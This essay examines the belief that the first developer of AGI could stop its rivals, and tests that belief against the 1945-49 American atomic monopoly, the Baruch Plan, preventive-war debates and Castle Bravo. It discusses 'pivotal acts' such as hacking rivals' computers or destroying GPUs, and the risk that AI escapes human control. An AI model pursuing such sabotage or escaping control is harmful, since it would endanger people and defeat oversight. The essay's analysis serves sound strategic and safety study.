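# The race to build AGI and the belief that the winner could stop its rivals

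## The belief that the first to build AGI could stop everyone else

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. Some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, and American politicians often describe the effort as a race against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, quotes President Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

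Much of the hurry to build AGI is about money. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that companies want AGI because it could replace workers, which would give its sellers a claim on a large part of the world's wages. But many people in the race also believe that whoever has AGI first could keep everyone else from getting it, or could at least dominate them. A company that cares only about profit can accept second place, but anyone who holds this belief may expect second place to mean living permanently on the winner's terms.

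Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", while some philosophers require it to match the best people in every cognitive domain. Forecasts vary too. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. According to Rendall and colleagues, many now expect AGI sooner, within a decade, and a few hold that it is already here.

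Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The usual explanation of how it could quickly follow AGI is an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. This loop can include chip design and manufacture as well as software. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the engineering work of AI coding agents. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

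In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called what the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A strategic monopoly is narrower. Its holder alone has a decisive capability and can keep others from getting it. A country could in principle hold such a monopoly on AGI without otherwise interfering with the rest of the world.

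### The claims that make up the belief

The belief sounds like a single idea, but it depends on several claims that can fail separately:

1. Someone can build AGI soon.
2. The first to build it pulls away from the rest.
3. The lead turns into power over others.
4. The builder controls the system.
5. The builder is willing to use the power against rivals.
6. Rivals are racing too.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or probably will. The second assumption covers both the growing lead and the power that results from it. The winner's willingness to use that power is part of the fear that an authoritarian state would use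 its advantage to dominate the world permanently. Aguirre adds what he calls the race's "unstated assumption", that the state that builds AGI can control it and that AGI will empower the society that has the most of it. He expects neither to hold.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. This view depends heavily on the assumption that the actor can control its AI. People who also expect very fast progress, but doubt that anyone could control the result, hold what the paper calls the extinction doctrine.

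The idea that the first developer to build AGI would pull away from its rivals rests mostly on the intelligence explosion. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, holds that even a small lead becomes insurmountable once AI does the research. Fast growth alone would not have this effect. If two developers' systems double in capability every month and one developer is a month ahead, the leader stays exactly twice as capable. That one-month lead grows to a factor of four, and then a hundred, only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a developer at capability level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but that it is far from obvious it would dominate one at level 29. A rival that steals or imitates the leader's models may stay that close.

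Proponents reason that a big lead in AGI would give power over others because AGI automates labour, which speeds up the economy and technology, and economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. Amadori and colleagues list the weapons that proponents have in mind, including massed autonomous drones, missile defences that cancel a nuclear deterrent, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will. Industrial nations have not even established contact with the Stone Age inhabitants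 of North Sentinel Island without consequences they would find unacceptable. These comparisons are evidence against the hope of spreading one's values by superior force, but weaker evidence against the smaller aim of stopping a rival's AI programme, because destroying data centres does not require governing anybody.

An intelligence explosion is the most likely way to get a huge lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no company or country has the advantage.

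Racers seldom say that they would be willing to use AGI to stop everyone else. In Aguirre's account, each is counting on being the best holder of that power and on using it benevolently. But they do believe their rivals would be willing to stop them, and that belief is enough reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint meant to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

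The six claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time. They are not independent, since an intelligence explosion would make several of them true at once. But even a 26 per cent chance is enough reason to race for someone who thinks the loser faces permanent subjection, so doubt about the claims weakens the case for racing much less than one might expect.

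### Ways to stop a rival

Advocates of racing tend to be vague about what the winner would do to stop its rivals. It could take a few kinds of action, which require quite different amounts of power.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch listed several ways the holder of AGI could sabotage its competitors, though he wrote the essay to argue against such acts. The holder could hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data. It could send out tiny robots to find and wreck the hardware that AI needs, without directly harming anyone. Or it could generate media campaigns that turn the law against a competitor.

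**Military coercion.** A state with overwhelming weapons could destroy rival programmes or, more easily, demonstrate the weapons and demand that the programmes close. Merely having the weapons would not be enough. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still built its own.

The winner could also stop its rivals by offering them a deal or bringing them into its coalition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, proposed that once an American victory was clear, the United States should offer China and others non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for a ban on the spread of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its strategy. Such offers work best when the other side already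 believes it has lost.

The first to build AGI might become so productive that its rivals cease to matter. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, discussed how large a rise in productivity this would take. One figure they considered was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise to outcompete the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. It would raise a billion dollars to ten trillion, about a tenth of today's world economy. He also thought that others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking theirs, unless a sudden jump in capability caught the world unprepared.

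The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a single act that ends the competition a "pivotal act". The term first appeared in a 2015 article and, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, spread some years later. Its official definition covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years from now, but people mostly use it to mean stopping all other AGI projects. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He wants to prevent human extinction. He reasons that if one careful group builds a safe AGI and leaves the other projects running, a less careful group will build an unsafe one within months. An AI weak enough to be harmless could not stop every other project on Earth, because that would require a very powerful system.

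Critch accepts that reasoning but rejects the plan, because he thinks the intention does damage long before anyone acts on it. Staff leave and talk, and other laboratories learn that a competitor means to destroy their equipment. Fearing for their property and even their personal safety, they hurry to build AGI first so that their own ideas about safety prevail. The laboratory with the plan must also staff itself with people willing to break into other companies, which makes it hard to run and frightening to leave in charge of AGI. Critch argues that a company close to AGI could instead demonstrate its surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders and let them bring in regulation.

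In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch sketched an alternative in which many states and companies each build part of a network that detects rogue AI and shuts down the hardware it runs on. Yudkowsky bluntly asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how alarming such measures are. His questions show that Critch's network needs coercion somewhere, but they don't refute Critch's point about how a secret plan by a single laboratory affects the others. Critch's approach also depends on a period when AI is impressive enough to persuade outsiders but not yet strong enough to make their consent irrelevant.

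### The security dilemma and the finish line

The frightened laboratories Critch describes face what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe, so both arm even if neither wants a war. AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody can count it the way they count missiles or aircraft, and the available tests of capability are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same laboratories and disagree widely about who is ahead.

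Most arms build-ups have no end point. A navy that falls behind this year can build more ships next year, and a government that catches its rival cheating on an agreement can respond in kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race must have a goal, so countries can't be in a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest. A decisive strategic advantage would end it. If AI offers no such advantage, losing is much less terrible because the loser can catch up in time. If it does, the last few months before the finish matter more than all the years before them, because the loser may have no later chance to catch up or retaliate.

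The belief that the first to build AGI could stop everyone else also gives the side that is behind a reason to attack before the leader succeeds. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is self-defeating because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also imply a danger of war between great powers. Rendall and colleagues think disbelief may limit the danger for now, since policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to go to war over it.

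The belief that the first to launch can stop everyone else can lead even a laboratory director who wants only to avoid a disaster to launch early. Suppose her system is ready and she puts the chance that it escapes control at 10 per cent, which six more months of testing would cut to 4 per cent. A rival three months behind her will launch as soon as it can, with a 15 per cent risk. If she holds the belief, she launches now and accepts the 10 per cent risk, because waiting would let the rival launch first, with its 15 per cent risk, and rule afterwards. Without the belief, she expects the rival to launch whatever she does, so she faces both risks. Together they come to about 23.5 per cent if she launches now and 18.4 per cent if she finishes her tests, so she waits.

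*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model. If a catastrophe would harm all players equally, that harm cancels out when each player compares going first with holding back, so even a very large shared danger slows nobody down. Making developers liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the prize, weakens the incentive to rush. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to pause, likewise finds that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side can be sure there is a race to win.

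## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one in New Mexico, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. No other state has been the only one with such a powerful weapon while a hostile rival worked to build it too, so these four years are the closest historical test of the belief that whoever gets a decisive technology first can stop others from getting it.

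### The race against Germany

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, began as a race. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence on the German programme. He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew and were acting on it, as the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* He was right about what they knew, but in 1942 they judged that a bomb would take more effort than Germany could afford and that nobody else was likely to succeed either, so they carried on with small-scale research on reactors. At about the same time, the Americans went into full production, partly to beat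 Germany to the bomb.

The Allies took about two years to be sure that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no serious progress. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule it out while any real doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists following the Allied armies to seize German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have still had some doubts until the following spring.

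Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that General Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later asked others who had joined for the same reason why they had stayed. The most common answer was that they wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat's account of his departure may be a little too neat. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that his biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British pushed him out because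 he had kept his Polish nationality and a quarrel over French scientists had made foreigners on the British team a nuisance. Either way, almost everyone else kept working on the bomb after Germany was no longer a rival.

### How long the monopoly was expected to last

After Hiroshima, American officials wanted to know how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The table gives some of the forecasts that historians have collected.

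| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, government science advisers | September 1944 | Other countries could catch up within four years |
| Franck Report, by scientists in Chicago | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 |
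| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. The Soviet test came eleven months after the CIA issued its forecast and well before the earliest date the agency had thought possible.

Groves was the best-informed person in the country, but his forecast was among the worst. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds that people with more access to secrets generally expected a longer monopoly. Groves had helped to buy up about 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, chiefly from the Belgian Congo, and most forecasters did not know this. He also asked industrialists who had built parts of the project how long the Soviets would need, and their answers, described in War on the Rocks, made him more confident. One thought it would take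 five years just to develop the very fine barrier that the uranium plant used to separate gases. In 1948 Groves told the public that the Soviets would need more than a decade even with a complete set of American blueprints.

Groves was right about the obstacles. According to Gordin, shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed the Soviets down more than physics did. But Groves did not account for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of food and housing in a ruined economy, send prospectors across Central Asia and strip factories from Eastern Europe. The physicists' estimate was closer partly because they ignored industrial difficulties that Stalin then overcame by terror. People who predicted "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1948, without adjusting for the time that had passed or specifying whether they meant a first test or a usable arsenal.

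Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists also worked inside the project and came closest to predicting how long the monopoly would last, so access to secrets cannot be the whole explanation. But Groves controlled who could see secret information. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern the bomb, describes how he won arguments by pointing out that his opponents lacked the facts, and how secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from challenging him. President Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last a long time came directly from Groves.

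### What the bombs could have done

The American arsenal was very small for most of the monopoly. The Department of Energy (1993) published official year-by-year figures. Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* is higher but shows the same steep rise after 1947.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total explosive power, millions of tons of TNT | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
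| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Hardly anyone knew at the time how many atomic bombs the United States had. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the country had fewer than ten. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were. As late as 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked in a speech whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said in the speech, which the Federation of American Scientists published in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), that only a few officials and senior officers knew.

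Delivering the bombs would also have been hard. As late as 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers adapted to carry them, all in one group based in New Mexico. In the first years after the war, none of the bases planners meant to attack from had a loading pit or a place to store the weapons. The bombs belonged to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the crews would have had to collect them before attacking. Target maps were poor because the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union, and planners did not know where most of the Soviet atomic plants were.

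In May 1949 a committee of officers gave the military chiefs an estimate of what a full atomic offensive would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the opening attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and cause four million other casualties. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity temporarily by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The estimate was for the last months of the monopoly, when the United States had more than ten times as many bombs as in 1947.

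The bomb was also of little use as an unspoken threat. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first hoped it would make the Soviets easier to deal with. By the end of 1945 he had seen that it was not helping him in negotiations, and he came to accept proposals for sharing control of it.

### The attempt to put the bomb under international control

The United States could also try to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union by arranging for no country to have it. Shock at the destruction of Hiroshima gave this idea wide public support. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Their consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which they finished in March.

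Oppenheimer's group thought that inspectors alone could not stop a government from cheating. They proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still operate power reactors, using fuel that the agency supplied and had treated to make it hard to use in bombs. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its knowledge, its plants and finally its bombs in stages.

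The plan relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing another isotope into the fuel to make it useless as an explosive. Other scientists correctly criticised this as impractical soon after the report came out.

Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he changed it. He left mining and refining to private companies. He demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to stop the Soviet Union from vetoing it in the Security Council. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

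The order of these steps mattered a great deal to Moscow because the Soviets would first have to reveal their uranium deposits, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. The Americans could then withdraw, having given up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

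On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Gromyko was asking the United States, the only country with bombs, to give them up first and trust the Soviet Union not to build any. Historians believe Moscow expected the Americans to refuse.

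In December the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended its chances. Talks continued without result until the Soviet test in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have stopped. Inspection was also a problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would have found the sites that American bombers needed to hit. Baruch's team saw little reason to offer more because they believed that the United States would keep its lead for decades if the talks failed. If they had known that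 the Soviets would have a bomb in three years, they would have had much more reason to compromise, or else to attack.

These talks still influence proposals for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a government holding a monopoly can seriously consider giving it up, but that support for doing so disappears quickly when relations get worse. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, most researchers treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though some want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of an international authority. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It therefore turns to an international monopoly on advanced AI, which many people favoured for atomic energy in the 1940s.

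### The case for preventive war

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Between 1945 and 1949, some prominent people in America and Britain argued for one against the Soviet Union, or for an ultimatum backed by the threat of one. They included the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. George Eliot, a well-known military analyst, wanted the United States to tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

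A member of one audience remembered the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was close to pacifism for much of his life, arguing that America should attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. By this account, Russell said that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb too, that history showed two such powers would sooner or later fight, and that only attacking first could prevent a war far worse than either world war. Other accounts have him proposing only a threat of war, as part of a plan for world peace. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, also favoured preventive war. He is remembered for asking why the Americans should wait until tomorrow to bomb the Soviets when they could do it today, but *Life* magazine printed the remark only after his death and dated it to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

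The United States and the Soviet Union never fought the nuclear war that Russell thought was bound to come, though this was partly luck, since they came close more than once. If he had been right, the argument for preventive war would have been hard to answer, because a terrible war in 1948 would have been better than a far worse one in 1968. But the advocates of preventive war treated the later war as certain when it was not, and they would have killed millions of people to avoid it.

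An ultimatum looks much more attractive than an attack, because it kills nobody if it succeeds. But the side making it has to be ready to carry out its threat, and the other side has to believe that giving in is better than being attacked. Stalin does not seem to have been very afraid of the bomb. He thought his much larger army could offset it until his scientists built one. The Americans also had to hide how few bombs they had, because the threat would have looked weaker if the Soviets had known.

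### Why Truman's government refused

The American public had just been through a world war and wanted its soldiers home. Many officials also thought that starting a war would violate American principles. An attack on a few atomic plants would probably have grown into a general war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American planners expected that in such a war the Soviet army would occupy much of Europe for at least a year and millions of people would die. The planners could not promise to destroy the Soviet atomic programme even in a general war, because they did not know where its sites were.

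Most officials also saw no need to hurry. They thought a Soviet bomb was years away and worried more about Soviet expansion in Europe, which they hoped to contain with alliances and economic aid. Many were so confident of the American lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. Fear of losing the monopoly was the main reason to attack, but the people in power felt little of it until the monopoly was over. Support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviets could already begin to strike back.

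Truman's feelings about the bomb also mattered. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) portrays a president who hated the bomb and never wanted to use it again. In July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the secretary of defence, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the military possession of the bombs. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he was refusing. This evidence comes mainly from the diary of Lilienthal, who by then ran the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed Forrestal on this, so he may have been glad to record Truman's doubts. Truman also told military leaders that September that he would order an atomic attack if he had to. He was evidently willing to use the bomb in a war that someone else started, but that is quite different from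 starting a war to protect a monopoly.

### Spies and the Soviet test

While the Americans debated how long the "atomic secret" would last, the Soviets already had much of it from several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project. One was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. Stalin decided to copy the American design rather than risk losing time on a new one, and the first Soviet bomb was very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

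The Americans also published useful information. In August 1945 the government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked. Groves supported publication, partly to justify the money he had spent and partly to define what his staff could discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets, but their secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies.

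Spying saved the Soviets time, but they still had to find the uranium and build the industry. The American attempt to buy up the world's uranium seems to have slowed them more than any other measure, and Gordin thinks it hampered them significantly. But it could not hold them back for twenty years, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people had a reason to look for it.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced the news on 23 September, to general astonishment. His government responded by racing further ahead, and in 1952 it tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The Soviets soon followed, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

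### The decision not to bomb China's programme

About fifteen years later the United States had another chance to stop a rival, with far greater military power. In the early 1960s China was close to building a bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct how the American government considered responding. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers looked at bombing China's nuclear sites and at covert raids, and they discussed military action with officials from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviets might help or at least stand aside, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

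Other officials doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much. A State Department study in October 1963 found that it would help China mainly by deterring attacks on Chinese territory. According to the study, even long-range missiles would not end America's enormous advantage, and the United States would go on facing border wars and communist insurgencies much as before. It concluded that "present policies require no change", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In September 1964 the senior advisers to Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China carried out the test a month later.

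The United States did not stop the Soviet Union or China from getting the bomb, but for different reasons. In 1963 the Americans had plenty of weapons, and they were watching China closely enough to announce its first test a few weeks before it took place. They could probably have seriously damaged the Chinese programme, at least for a while, but chose not to. However, they had less at stake than in 1949, because the Soviet Union had long since ended their monopoly. Their restraint over China is therefore only moderate evidence about what a government would do to protect a monopoly that it thought would let it rule the world.

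### Would AGI make the difference?

The United States, first of all, lacked the means to stop the Soviet Union. Until 1948 it had too few bombs to defeat the Soviets, and until the monopoly ended it did not know where most of their atomic programme was. By the time it had a large arsenal, the monopoly was nearly over. It also lacked the will to attack, but it is hard to say how much that mattered on its own, because many people objected to a preventive war on the grounds that it would be long, bloody and uncertain. A quick and bloodless way of stopping the Soviets might have won many of them over. Bad forecasts also made American leaders feel that they had time, so they neither offered the Soviets a better deal nor prepared seriously to stop them.

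People who believe in a decisive lead in AI can reasonably reply that AGI might be able to find a rival's hidden facilities and help build its own successor, neither of which the bomb could do. AGI could search satellite images and intercepted messages for a rival's data centres, then disable them with a cyberattack that killed nobody. Above all, if it set off an intelligence explosion, the lead would grow, whereas the American lead in atomic weapons shrank. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a related difference. Once a country has a secure second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack, more bombs add little to its strength. Nobody has yet identified a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

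This reply shows that the atomic case cannot rule out a lasting monopoly on AGI. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) compares the bomb's history to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", useful for its warnings but not as a map. However, the reply holds only if AGI provides all these powers before a competitor catches up, and AI developers lack the advantages that the United States had in 1945. The Americans built the bomb in secret, in a country that no enemy could easily reach, and controlled nearly all of the known raw material, yet they kept their monopoly for only four years. A company with a lead of a few months would have far less time to turn it into the power to stop everyone else, and its leaders would have to recognise that they had this power in time to use it.

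If AGI made it possible to stop a rival without killing anyone, the moral objection that weighed heavily with Truman would be much weaker. A government could then be tempted to attack much earlier, and its rivals would have good reason to fear that it would.

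## How people came to see the danger of nuclear weapons

Truman's horror of the bomb seems to have begun with evidence that most people did not see. On 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, he received reports and photographs of what the bomb had done and ordered a halt to atomic attacks. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Most Americans knew only that a powerful new weapon had ended the war. About 86 per cent of those polled soon afterwards approved of its use, according to *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), a history of how nuclear weapons came to seem unacceptable.

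Another poll from 1945 offered more choices, and researchers repeated it seventy years later. War on the Rocks gives the results:

| What should Truman have done? | 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped both bombs, as he did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrated the bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

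### What the public saw of Hiroshima

Radiation worried American officials because it made the bomb look like poison gas, which President Roosevelt had publicly called "terrible and inhumane" in 1943. The Franck Report had made the same comparison before Hiroshima, suggesting that public opinion might one day rule out atomic bombs as it had gas. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, General Groves and the War Department worked hard to play them down.

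In Japan, the American occupation authorities banned reports on the effects of the bombs and sent photographs and films to Washington. The Japan Times' *The pure horror of Hiroshima* (2009) says the ban covered scientific papers until the last months of the occupation, so for more than six years Japanese scientists could not get data that might have helped them treat survivors. When Takashi Nagai published *The Bells of Nagasaki*, his book about the bombing, the censors made him include an American appendix on the sack of Manila.

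The journalist John Hersey got around the censors by going to Japan. He spent three weeks there in May 1946 interviewing survivors, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey's "Hiroshima"*. His article followed six of them, including a clerk, a doctor, a tailor's widow and a German priest. *The New Yorker* devoted its entire 31 August issue to the article. According to Aphelis' *Noiseless Flash*, the ABC radio network broadcast a shortened version in four parts, about fifty newspapers serialized the article, and Albert Einstein ordered a thousand copies of the magazine.

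Hersey's article reached a huge audience but did not start a mass movement. Tannenwald finds that until the early 1950s the American public stayed fairly calm about the bomb and radiation was not a significant issue. One likely reason is that Americans could pity the people in the article without fearing for themselves, since no other country had the bomb yet. In 1950 some 500 million people worldwide signed the Stockholm appeal to ban nuclear weapons, but a communist-led organisation ran the campaign and it suited Soviet policy, so Western governments could easily dismiss it.

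### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a territory it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The planners expected an explosion equal to 6 million tons of TNT, or 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The full explanation for the larger yield is still classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but physicists usually attribute it to a form of lithium in the fuel that the designers had wrongly expected to contribute very little.

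The explosion dug a crater more than a mile wide and 250 feet deep. Because the fireball touched the reef, it lifted a great mass of pulverised coral into the air, and the coral fell back as radioactive ash. The largest bomb ever tested, a 50-megaton Soviet bomb in 1961, produced much less fallout because its fireball never reached the ground.

The planners had considered the danger to the nearest inhabited islands. *The Bravo Accident* explains that they expected any debris blowing toward the atoll of Rongelap to take 12 to 15 hours to get there, by which time its radioactivity would have fallen to a safe level. The debris arrived within a few hours. The government blamed a change in the wind, but a Pentagon study published in 2013 found that the force of the explosion had dumped the fallout nearby.

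People on Rongelap, 110 miles from the test site, suffered burning skin and eyes, vomiting and diarrhoea, and in the following weeks many developed skin lesions and lost hair. American forces evacuated 236 islanders and 28 of their own servicemen, but did not reach the people of Rongelap and Utirik until two days after the test. American doctors then treated and studied the islanders under a programme called Project 4.1, whose staff had orders to discuss it only with people who needed to know.

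In April representatives of the Marshall Islanders asked the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to make the Americans take every precaution and pay for the damage. American officials called the suggestions "eminently reasonable" but continued testing. They also said the islanders had no medical reason to expect permanent harm. Some islands remained uninhabitable for years, and the victims of Bravo received no compensation until the mid-1960s.

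The world learned about the fallout through a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. It had been 14 miles outside the danger area, which the US Navy had declared to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. Nobody had warned the crew, and American radar and aircraft did not spot them. Ash fell on all 23 men. They were ill when they reached port on 14 March, and Japanese newspapers soon reported it. Later research estimated their exposure at 290 roentgens, while the Atomic Energy Commission allowed its own staff no more than 3.9.

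American officials tried to limit the political damage. They refused to tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained, because the answer might have revealed how the bomb worked. They asked the Japanese government whether any of the fishermen had communist connections, and it found none. When a cannery on the American west coast discovered three radioactive tuna from Japan, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. In September one of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of a liver illness that radiation may have made worse. The United States gave his widow about $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million for its losses from the tests.

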